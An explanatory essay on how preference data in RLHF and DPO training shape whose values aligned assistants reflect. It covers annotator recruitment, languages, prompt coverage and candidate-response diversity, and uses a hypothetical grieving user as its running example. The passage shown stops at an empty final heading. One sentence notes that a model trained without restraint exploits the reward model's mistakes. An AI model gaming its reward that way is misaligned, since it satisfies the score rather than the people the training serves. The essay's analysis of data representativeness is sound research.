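# How data availability shapes whose preferences aligned AI models represent

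## How human preferences reach a language model

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on preference data, which are records of human judgments about which of several answers is better. These data let a developer convey qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as tact or a sensible degree of caution. The people who give the judgments, called annotators, may be paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users of a product. They are a small fraction of the people who will use the model, and some kinds of people are much easier to recruit than others. Preference data are also much easier to collect in some languages, and for some kinds of conversation, than in others.

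In a hypothetical case, a woman tells an assistant that her father died on Sunday and that she does not know how to get through the week. She does not mention whether she is religious. The model produces two replies. One includes a short prayer and suggests that she call someone from her congregation. The other leaves religion out and recommends sleep, old friends and perhaps a grief counsellor. The developer asks a hundred annotators which reply is better, though real projects rarely collect that many judgments on one message. Nearly all of the annotators are secular, and ninety choose the secular reply. The developer will then train a model on these votes. Although the annotators judged honestly and carefully, their votes are a poor guide to what would have comforted the woman if she is devout.

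### From text predictor to assistant

The developer starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, mostly from web pages, so it continues whatever it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France by adding the same question about Germany and Italy. Given the woman's message, such a model might well produce a second mourner's post from the same forum.

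Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this text predictor into a model that answers. The developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them, using the same prediction objective as before but applying it only to the answer. The template for what follows is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report hiring about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for this stage, which used about 13,000 prompts (the texts to which the model responds). Developers now use far more examples, around a million in the open recipe that Lambert describes, and other language models write most of them. Human preferences already shape the model at this stage, because the example answers, whether written by people or by earlier models, teach it how to respond to, for instance, someone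 who is grieving.

To collect comparisons, the developer has the model generate several responses to each of a set of prompts, then asks annotators to choose between them. Comparing responses is easier than writing them. Most people can tell which of two condolence messages is better, even if they couldn't write a good one. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and because each ranking orders every pair of responses in it, it yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Many developers instead use a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but often reduce the answer to a win for A or B before training. An annotator who found a prayer in a condolence message mildly out of place and one who found it offensive then end up with the same record.

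The winning answer was better than the other answers shown, but not necessarily good. Lambert stresses that the options may all have been right or all wrong.

The developer next fits a reward model, which gives an answer a single score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two candidate responses to the same prompt, r(a) and r(b) are their scores, and P is the probability that an annotator picks a. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. If a scores 1 point higher than b, P is about 73%, and if it scores 2.2 points higher, P is about 90%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change P, because P depends only on the gap between the scores.

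Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it lowers −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the model has scored the rejected answer higher. If the only data are ninety votes against ten, the best fit is a gap of ln(90/10), or about 2.2 points, in favour of the secular reply. The formula has no term for who was judging. Because a reward model is normally a language model with one extra layer that outputs a number, what it learns from this comparison also affects its scores for messages that no annotator saw.

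The last stage is reinforcement learning, which gives the whole procedure its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT went through this with 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. A model that chases the score without restraint soon exploits the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. The quantity to maximize is the average of

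r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the SFT model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the ideal solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β).

Suppose the SFT model was equally likely to give the grieving woman either reply. Under that expression, with β = 1, a gap of 2.2 points makes the secular reply nine times as likely as the religious one, which matches the annotators' vote. With β = 0.5 and the same votes, it becomes 81 times as likely, so the model gives the reply preferred by ten per cent of annotators only about once in 82 replies. Actual training only approximates the ideal solution, but engineers choose the strength of the penalty, and that choice affects how much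 of a minority's preference survives.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where a program can supply the reward. For tasks without checkable answers, such as writing a condolence message, they still depend on someone's judgment of what is better.

### Training without a reward model, or without people

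Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. The ideal solution just given defines the best model in terms of the scores r, and DPO rearranges it to define the scores in terms of the model. Solving for r gives β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. The resulting training objective contains only the language model and the preference pairs. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

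DPO is simpler to run and takes less compute, but it uses the same ninety votes from annotators and makes the same assumption about how choices reflect scores. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, therefore extends almost all of his analysis of RLHF to DPO.

AI feedback is a bigger change, because a model gives the judgments in place of people. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Its developers write a list of principles. A model first criticizes and rewrites its own answers using those principles, which produces examples for fine-tuning. It then picks the better of two answers, which produces preference data. Developers use AI feedback largely because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human judgment costs about a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. Many developers mix human and AI feedback, but the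 proportions are unknown for the latest models.

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, argue that AI feedback relocates the problem of whom to recruit rather than removing it, since the judging model and whoever writes its prompt now make the decisions that data contributors would otherwise make. In the grief case, a principle such as "choose the more supportive reply" leaves the judging model to decide whether a prayer is supportive, based on its earlier training. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy with little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias. The claim about human data assumes that the developer asked the right people.

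### Preference data as a survey

A developer who collects preference data is in effect running an opinion poll. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, makes this comparison and advises developers to start as a pollster would, by defining the population they want to represent. Survey researchers describe what can go wrong after that with a framework called total survey error, which separates errors of representation (the wrong people answered) from errors of measurement (the answers do not capture what the researcher wanted to know). Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, extended the framework beyond surveys to posts and clicks on online platforms. They also distinguish error, which is any gap between the value obtained and the true one, from bias, which is a systematic gap in one direction.

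The **target population** is the set of people whose preferences the data are meant to represent. In the grief case, that could be everyone who uses the assistant, only people in mourning, or everyone affected by its answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to a specific group: their contractors, themselves as writers of the instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. They did not claim that this was the right group. The right group depends on whether annotators are there to extend the designers' own judgment, supply evidence, or exercise authority on the public's behalf, a distinction Coyne draws.

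The **sampling frame** is the pool from which a researcher can draw. For paid annotation it is the workforce of a labelling company or a crowdwork website, and for thumbs-up buttons in an app it is the app's users. **Coverage error** comes from the mismatch between this pool and the target population. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), for example, sparse Chinese participation on the crowdwork platform Prolific made it hard to balance the sample. Similarly, if the labelling company has hardly any devout workers, the grief data have a coverage error before annotation begins.

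Collecting more data from the same pool of people reduces **sampling error**, the error due to chance in who is drawn, but it does not add people the pool leaves out. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) give a well-known example in *balance*, a guide to a software package for correcting skewed samples. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* polled ten million people about the coming presidential election, received about 2.4 million replies, and predicted a clear victory for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won easily. The magazine had taken its names from its own readers, telephone lists and club memberships, which left out many poorer voters.

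The *Digest* had a second, possibly worse problem. Only 24% of those polled replied, and people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to do so. This is **nonresponse error**, which occurs when the people who take part differ from those who were asked but did not. Annotators can likewise turn down a job, abandon it, or skip single items. OpenAI instructed its contractors to skip tasks that were very unclear or that they lacked the expertise to judge. A secular annotator might reasonably skip a question about the wording of a funeral prayer, but many such skips leave less data on the subjects that annotators know least about.

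Measurement error enters when annotators compare replies. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that RLHF assumes that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many annotators' answers recovers the true signal. Any of these assumptions can fail. Asked which reply is more "helpful", one annotator may look for information, another for emotional support and another for something to do next, so their votes don't measure the same thing. Annotators also judge replies meant for someone else, such as a grieving user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors, who had not written the prompts, might misread what the user wanted.

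### People, situations and candidate responses

Preference data differs from a poll in one respect. A pollster writes the questions and answer options and gives everyone the same ones. In preference data, the questions are prompts and the options are candidate responses, and both are samples with their own gaps. People, prompts and responses can therefore each be scarce.

People are the obvious one. The hundred annotators included almost no believers, and recruiting some would help.

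Preference data can cover some situations poorly even when the annotators perfectly represent humanity. If no prompt concerns a death in the family, nobody's views on that subject get recorded. OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers trying out earlier versions on a test page, and for most of the project it admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The contractors therefore rarely got to judge responses on subjects those customers didn't ask about.

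Candidate responses limit which preferences annotators can express, and they are the easiest part of the process to overlook. They usually come from the model in training or a closely related one, because comparing a model's own answers is the most useful way to improve it. If the supervised fine-tuned model never writes a prayer, annotators must choose between two secular replies. A devout annotator can pick the warmer one but cannot record that both lack the prayer, which mattered most to her.

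When any of these is almost entirely missing, the result is a data desert, meaning a population, language or situation with little or no usable data. Methods that fix one kind of scarcity do not fix the others. For example, weighting counts under-represented respondents more heavily, so it works only if there are some respondents to weight, and it cannot add a reply that the model never generated.

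A skewed sample need not do harm, because the error depends on how differently the missing people would have voted. Suppose a share m of the target population is missing, and a reply would win the votes of a proportion p of the people present and q of the people missing. The measured support is then off by m × (p − q). For simplicity, suppose half of the assistant's users are religious, all the annotators are secular, and 90% of secular users but only 30% of religious users prefer the secular reply. The data show 90% support for a reply that only 60% of all users would choose, an error of 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 30 percentage points. With β = 0.5, as before, the model gives the secular reply 81 times as often as the religious one, compared with 2.25 times if the sample had been accurate. If religious users had the same preferences as secular ones, the error would be zero, and the cheap sample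 would have served as well as an expensive one.

The ease of collecting data may affect whose preferences a model represents. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on how differently the people missing from the data would have chosen and on how training handles that difference.

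## Who gives the feedback, and in which languages

Most of what outsiders know about the early annotators comes from short, voluntary surveys. OpenAI ran one during its 2020 work on summarizing text, and 21 people answered. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the annotators varied in age and nationality but were more likely to be White and American.

Two years later, 19 of the roughly 40 contractors behind InstructGPT answered a similar survey. Ouyang and colleagues found that about three quarters of the respondents were under 35 and nearly 90% had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each (about four people), followed by American at 17%. About half of the contractors did not respond. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what AI companies have published about their training, describes the contractors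 as based mainly in Southeast Asia and the United States, but the survey recorded ethnicity and nationality, not where they lived.

Anthropic went further and published its data in 2022. The dataset, known as HH for "helpful and harmless", holds about 169,000 comparisons, all in English. Its annotators, who lived in the United States, chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. The number of annotators is less clear. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, put it at 115. But 115 people also answered a demographic survey in a related Anthropic project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), for which 324 crowdworkers tried to provoke models into harmful replies. So 115 may be a count of survey respondents, in which case the true total is higher.

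A few people did much of the work behind HH. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes about 30 regular workers and a second group who mostly tried to provoke harmful responses. Roughly half of the regulars came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. In a typical week, the roughly fifteen MTurk workers supplied 80 to 85% of the regulars' comparisons. HH doesn't show which annotator made which choice, and the demographic survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether, for example, older annotators chose differently from younger ones.

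A headcount can therefore flatter a dataset. One way to correct it is to calculate the effective number of contributors,

1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of the data that person i supplied. The result equals the headcount if everyone contributes equally, and falls towards 1 as one person takes over. For WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, 56 contractors supplied the data, and *WebGPT* (2021) reports that the top five provided about half. Its effective number of contributors is at most about 18. In Anthropic's red-teaming project, around 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks, so the 324 participants count for no more than about 77.

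Volunteer projects can recruit far more people. LAION, a German non-profit, started OpenAssistant in 2022, and over 13,000 volunteers contributed to it in 35 languages, hundreds of times as many people as contributed to InstructGPT. But Ziems and colleagues report that 89.1% of OpenAssistant's annotators were male and that their median age was 26. Men made up about half of the respondents in surveys of InstructGPT's contractors and Anthropic's red-teamers.

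### Two attempts at a broader sample

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tried to collect feedback from a more representative group of people. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 participants through the crowdwork platform Prolific, who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. For Britain and the United States, they drew samples that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they opened 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each region of the world a similar number of places. Unlike HH, PRISM also links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

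The sample still skewed White, Western and educated, as the researchers acknowledge, and everyone in it spoke English. The two national samples increased the overall Western skew because each had to include at least 300 people. Most participants (84%) had used a language model, either directly or inside another product, and only 10% were not at all familiar with such models.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset (Zhang and colleagues) is larger and has a much smaller share of English. Its 3,603 annotators came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. Meta hired them through a data-labelling platform. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each country, but not on education or region. The same team also ran a separate survey of 15,000 people that matched national populations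 on education and region. Ziems and colleagues incorrectly report the survey's participants as the dataset's.

| Dataset (year of paper) | Annotators | Source of annotators | What is known of them | Share not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI | Young, mostly graduates; many Filipino, Bangladeshi or American (19 answered) | Under 4% |
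| HH (2022) | 115, possibly more | MTurk and Upwork, US only | Mostly White, mostly graduates | 0% |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Over 13,000 | Online volunteers | 89% male, median age 26 | About 50% |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | Prolific; 75 countries of birth | Skewed White, Western and educated | 1% |
| Community Alignment (2026) | 3,603 | Labelling platform, five countries | 2,215 balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | 66% |

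Community Alignment is the best of these datasets for studying disagreement between countries because it has many annotators from each of its five countries. None are from Africa, the Arab world or China. PRISM covers 38 countries, but it has only 1,500 participants, so most countries have few. Neither dataset represents humanity as a whole, and even Community Alignment's balanced subset provides little evidence of how people with less schooling would have chosen.

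### How the pool narrows

A sample can end up like this without anyone meaning to exclude people. To become an annotator, a person needs internet access, an account on a platform that accepts people from their country, the right language, pay they find worthwhile and some willingness to do the task. Small disadvantages at each step multiply. If a population is split into two equal groups, and members of one pass each of these five steps at two thirds the rate of the other, counting only people who passed the earlier steps, the ratio between the groups among annotators is (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13. The disadvantaged group then supplies about 12% of the annotators.

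Internet access is the first requirement for giving feedback because the work is done online. People without it aren't chatbot users either, so excluding them matters little if a developer wants to represent only current users. It matters if the developer wants to represent everyone the model's answers affect. Ziems and colleagues give the example of patients whose doctor uses a language model to take clinical notes. The patients may never use the model, but its mistakes end up in their records.

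Recruiting through online platforms also narrows who gives feedback. Anthropic recruited its MTurk workers only from the United States. For PRISM, Prolific's pool of workers limited who could take part before the researchers set any quotas. Outside Britain and the United States, most of those workers were in Europe and North America, and Kirk and colleagues could open a country study only where Prolific had more than one eligible worker. Samples matched to a census were available for only two countries.

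In a country where people mostly learn English at school, recruiting English speakers probably also selects for education and income. A quota for that country doesn't help, because recruiters fill it with the same English speakers.

Pay affects who joins and how much they do, and the same rate can be a good wage in one place and too low to be worthwhile in another. For the red-teaming project, Anthropic paid MTurk workers $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, which it estimated was at least California's minimum wage of $15 an hour, and paid Upwork workers $20 an hour. PRISM paid £9 an hour, or about £10.50 for the average session. Meta paid $28 to $90 an hour for Community Alignment, depending on the annotator's country and education.

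Whether a developer pays by the hour or by the task matters too. Anthropic paid its MTurk workers by the task, and they took on more work than the Upwork freelancers and moved through conversations faster. This is why about fifteen people could supply so much of the regulars' data. Some red-teamers also reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, which let them finish more tasks with little thought.

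Journalists have reported far lower pay for other AI work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a January 2023 *Time* article reporting that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. It also cites a December 2024 report that Scale AI, one of InstructGPT's two sources of contractors, was accused of widespread wage theft. Making a model less toxic need not involve comparing answers, so the Kenyan figure may be weak evidence of what preference annotators earned. But it does show that the published research projects are a poor guide to conditions across the industry.

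Even people who can take part may not want to. OpenAssistant offered no wage and attracted mostly young men. Red-teamers have to read offensive text, so the people it would upset most have the most reason to decline, although a developer would presumably like to know what upsets them. The demographic surveys have the same problem, since only 115 of Anthropic's 324 red-teamers filled theirs in.

Many developers then apply their own filter. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested how often candidate annotators agreed with its researchers about which text was sensitive and which answers were better, aiming for at least 75% agreement on each. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging and took the answers into account. For Llama 2, Meta tested whether annotators shared its quality criteria and followed its guidelines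 on sensitive topics, though Chalkidis notes that this may have applied only to the people who wrote example answers. Anthropic chose prolific MTurk workers and did not filter them by agreement.

A test of agreement is a sensible way to catch careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones. If OpenAI's researchers had ranked the secular condolence message first, a devout candidate who ranked the prayer first would have lost marks for an honest answer. Screening does not appear to have made the workers agree more with one another. OpenAI also hired an untested group from the same two sources, and its members agreed 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. But this comparison can't show what people from outside those sources would have chosen.

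### Shares of the web and shares of the feedback

Some languages are underrepresented both in the text a base model learns from and in the preference data collected later. The evidence is better for the text. In August 2026, the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* compared the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in it. English accounts for nearly half of all addresses. Languages of wealthy countries are well represented online, while those spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have far less presence than their number of speakers would suggest, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. The World Bank concludes that AI models often lack the accuracy and nuance to be useful in places where information is hardest to get, and calls for investment in text data and local AI development.

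The analysis counts web addresses, which are only a rough guide to a model's training data because pages differ in length and developers discard many of them. Ziems and colleagues explain that this filtering tends to worsen the imbalance. Language-identification software is unreliable for languages with little text, and filters that use Wikipedia as the standard for good writing remove text in minority dialects. In mC4, a multilingual collection of web text, English has 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Javanese has a tiny fraction of that.

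A language's share of preference data can be very different from its share of the web. English accounts for almost half of web addresses, but it made up over 96% of InstructGPT's data, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true figure might be 99% or more. HH is entirely in English, so German and Japanese, which are common on the web, are as absent from it as Javanese is. English makes up only a third of Community Alignment.

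A shortage of text and a shortage of preference data should cause different problems. If a language has little text online, a base model may write it badly or get local facts wrong. If it has plenty of text but no preference data, the model may write it well but learn what counts as tactful, cautious and helpful from people who judged answers in English. A reward model will score a German reply even if nobody ever compared two German replies. If the grieving woman writes to the assistant in German, she might get a grammatically perfect condolence message that follows American ideas about how to console someone, and more German web text would not fix that.

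A dataset with a high share of non-English data can still cover poorer countries badly. Community Alignment's other languages are French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and two of those are mainly languages of rich European countries. Accounts of OpenAssistant agree that a few languages dominate but conflict on which ones. Ziems and colleagues put German second after English, at 20%, with Spanish at 10%, while Zhang and colleagues call the dataset predominantly English and Spanish.

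Language coverage is also not a reliable measure of how diverse the annotators are. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but almost all of its text is in English. A Nigerian who answers in English can add a view that an American sample lacks, but Nigerians who speak only Hausa are still left out. OpenAssistant covers 35 languages, but a comparison in any of them was probably made by a young man.

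### What the laboratories disclose

The findings above concern research projects and the first generation of assistants. Outsiders know very little about who gives the feedback for current commercial models. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents on six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Nearly all the detail about annotators came from the early papers. After InstructGPT, OpenAI published nothing on how it hires, selects or prepares annotators. Alibaba published nothing on this for Qwen, and neither did Google for Gemma.

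The other companies disclosed only a few details. For Gemini, Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain" data projects, but did not specify whether these include preference data. Anthropic wrote that it works with several data work platforms, which engage and manage workers whose tasks include choosing between model outputs. It also mentioned adding some non-English feedback for Claude 2, but did not say how much. For Llama 4, Meta described mixing human data from unnamed vendors with model-generated data. None of these statements gives the number of annotators, the countries they live in or the languages they work in.

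It is also unclear how far the companies have moved towards specialists. They have a reason to do so, because as models take on harder work, fewer people can tell a correct answer from a plausible one. WebGPT's contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree, which OpenAI attributed to the difficulty of the tasks, and Meta's pay scale for Community Alignment took education into account. But an accountant, who can judge tax advice better than a random member of the public, is no better at judging whether a mourner would want a prayer. If a company used the same experts for both questions, its data on tax would improve, but its data on grief would reflect the preferences of a narrower group of people.

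User ratings could widen the pool again, since they come from people who use the product, in whichever languages they use it. Companies have drawn on website users before. Anthropic first trained HH's reward models on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and Meta used Stack Exchange data for Llama 2. But only some users choose to give ratings. LMArena, a public site where volunteers compare replies from two anonymous models, covers 96 languages, yet the vast majority of its data is in English, and Ziems and colleagues warn that such open participation may favour AI researchers, enthusiasts and people from industrialized countries. A thumbs-up button inside an ordinary chatbot reaches people who would never visit such a site, but those who press it may not resemble those who don't, and any difference could vary by country.

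Public datasets are smaller than private ones and may differ from them in other ways. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, six times as many as in Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the largest open multilingual preference dataset. Private data could be more diverse than anything public, because large companies can afford to recruit in many countries and have users in most of them. It could also be narrower, if the companies rely on a few vendors and a rising share of graduates. Public and private data also overlap. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models partly on HH, so the choices of Anthropic's American crowdworkers influenced another company's model.

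Outsiders therefore cannot estimate how much of the target population is missing from the companies' own feedback, let alone how differently those people would have chosen.

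## Which situations and answers people are asked to judge

Even annotators who matched the world's population in every respect could vote only on the prompts and candidate responses that the developer showed them.

### Who asks about what

PRISM offers some evidence on prompts, because its participants wrote their own. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something tied to their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

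The researchers then grouped the opening messages by meaning. About 70% fell into one of 22 topics, such as abortion, job searches or recipes. For each topic, they estimated how gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected the chance that someone would raise it, holding the type of conversation constant. Of these estimates, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance alone. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants, and people from every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did.

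A sample with too few older people will therefore probably have too few questions about elections. But identity only weakly predicts topic. In 84% of small clusters of similar messages, the mix of people was at least as varied as random draws would give. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. The instructions had a more consistent effect, since the type of conversation was significantly related to every topic except climate change. A developer who wants judgments about bereavement should ask for messages about it rather than rely on wider recruitment to produce them.

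The topic of a conversation affects which models' answers people prefer. Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models by how often each one's answers beat the others'. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. The ranking also depended on where participants came from. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these regional shifts may be noise, because rankings from random groups of 100 participants varied enough by chance to make the order of the top ten models unclear.

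The researchers also applied their ranking method to data from LMArena, then known as Chatbot Arena, where people ask for more help with coding and other practical tasks. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better there than in PRISM. This may be because the subjects differ, but it may also be because the people or their reasons for taking part differ. Style is part of the explanation, because PRISM's participants marked answers down for refusing to engage and, less severely, for phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". A model is more likely to produce such phrases when someone asks about abortion than when someone asks for code. However, the text features the researchers measured accounted for only 6% of the variation in scores.

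The mix of subjects can reverse which style of answer wins overall, even if the same people vote the same way on each subject. Suppose, for illustration, that a cautious style wins 70% of comparisons on value-laden subjects and 40% on everyday ones. About 61% of PRISM's conversations were of the two guided types. If those were all value-laden and the others all everyday, the cautious style would win 58% of comparisons overall. If only a tenth of real use is value-laden, it would win 43% there.

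This is mainly a problem for leaderboards, which average over prompts. A reward model scores each answer given its prompt, so it can in principle learn that caution suits one subject and not another. It is less reliable on subjects with too few comparisons, because it has to extrapolate from what people preferred on other subjects.

### Uses that annotators may never have met

People also differ in what they rely on a model to do. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) describes interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, journalism and education. With some exceptions, interviewees in the Global South used the models more ambitiously, often to fill gaps left by a shortage of lawyers, teachers or journalists. Those in Europe, North America and Oceania were typically more wary of the risks.

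In Singapore's small claims tribunals, for instance, people appear without lawyers, and a chatbot gives them legal information. An interviewee in the United Arab Emirates described an AI tutor that translates lessons between English and Arabic for thousands of students. Journalists in South Africa and India use models to draft routine sports reports. In Mexico, one teacher had students check ChatGPT's answers to mathematics and physics questions, while some schools elsewhere in the country have only one computer.

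These interviews cover about two people per country and only three professions, so they can't show how common any of these uses is. Several of the examples come from Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are among the richest countries in the world, so the divide isn't simply between rich and poor countries. But the examples do show why annotators might misjudge an answer. An annotator who has never faced a tribunal without a lawyer may vote for an answer that advises consulting one, because it sounds responsible to someone who could afford it, even though the advice is nearly useless to a person in that position. Popken and Raman add that none of the AI companies they interviewed reported having evaluated harms in numerous countries at once.

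Developers also leave subjects out on purpose. For part of the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues at Meta used ready-made prompts so that many people would judge answers to the same message. They had Llama 3.3 70B write these prompts and told it to avoid physical health, mental and emotional health, politics, and human and civil rights, among other subjects. The grieving woman's message would probably have been excluded under emotional health. Annotators also wrote their own prompts, and the instructions suggested religion, family and politics as possible themes, so the dataset as a whole does not lack these subjects. But the ready-made prompts best show how differently people judge answers to the same message, and they leave out several of the subjects on which people are likely to disagree most.

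### Four answers with the same values

Even a well-chosen prompt reveals little about people's preferences if all the candidate responses take the same view. To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues compared what people in five countries wanted from a chatbot with what 21 models wrote.

They described values using two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey with questions such as how important God is and whether abortion is justifiable. One scale runs from **traditional** values, which stress religion, family ties, authority and national pride, to **secular-rational** values, which put more weight on reason and individual choice. The other runs from **survival** values, which put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust in outsiders, to **self-expression**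 values, such as personal autonomy, tolerance, environmental protection and having a say in decisions.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and each participant saw 20 of them. Every prompt came with four short answers, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer. The researchers hand-picked the other three from answers the model wrote to reflect different values, one for each end of a scale and one balanced between them. For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of Inglehart and Welzel's.

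The researchers scored each person's choices as 1 for secular-rational, 0.5 for balanced and 0 for traditional, then averaged them. They did the same for self-expression and survival. Most people scored near the middle, but in every country a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four possible combinations. The five countries looked much alike, which was unexpected because Inglehart and Welzel's scales explain much of the difference between countries in the original survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the similarity arose because the prompts were everyday and non-political. On such prompts, at least, a representative American sample already includes people who disagree along these lines, so a developer would not need to go abroad to find them.

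The models varied far less. Each of the 21 models answered the same prompts 20 times in free text, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged where each answer stood relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' average scores leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The models that the paper dates are from late 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

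Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. They took the models' lowest score on each of the two scales and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure is therefore the share of people whose values put them in the models' part of the map, not the share of answers that people liked.

People chose the default answer more often than the 25% expected if they had picked at random from the four options. It received 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers excluded all of these choices from the main analysis because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it gave those values two of the four options. When they put these choices back in, the overall results shifted towards self-expression,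 though many people in every country remained on the survival side. The scale from traditional to secular-rational values stayed balanced.

The default may have won so often because it suited people's values, or because an answer written without instructions to reflect a value reads better. The survey doesn't show which. Either way, the 41% overstates how badly the models' answers suited people. The gap between the United States and India is also slightly at odds with the finding that the countries were alike. The default's style may suit Americans best, or translation may have made the default worse.

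The more important result for preference data is that sets of candidate answers often lack traditional or survival values. Developers usually generate candidates by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in word choice. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged over the models, only 15% of sets of four generated this way contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one survival answer. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

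Drawing more answers is an expensive way round this. If each answer has a probability p of being traditional, the chance that a set of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a set of four answers has a 15% chance of including a traditional one, the chance that any single answer is traditional, p, is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 answers per prompt for 60% of sets to include a traditional answer, and more if some prompts almost never produce one.

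Suppose a perfectly representative panel judged the usual sets of four answers, and half its members would pick a traditional answer whenever they saw one. Since 15% of sets contain one, traditional answers would win 7.5% of all choices. In the other 85% of sets, the same people would be choosing based on length, warmth or wording. Anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that hardly anybody wanted a traditional answer.

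### Asking for answers that differ

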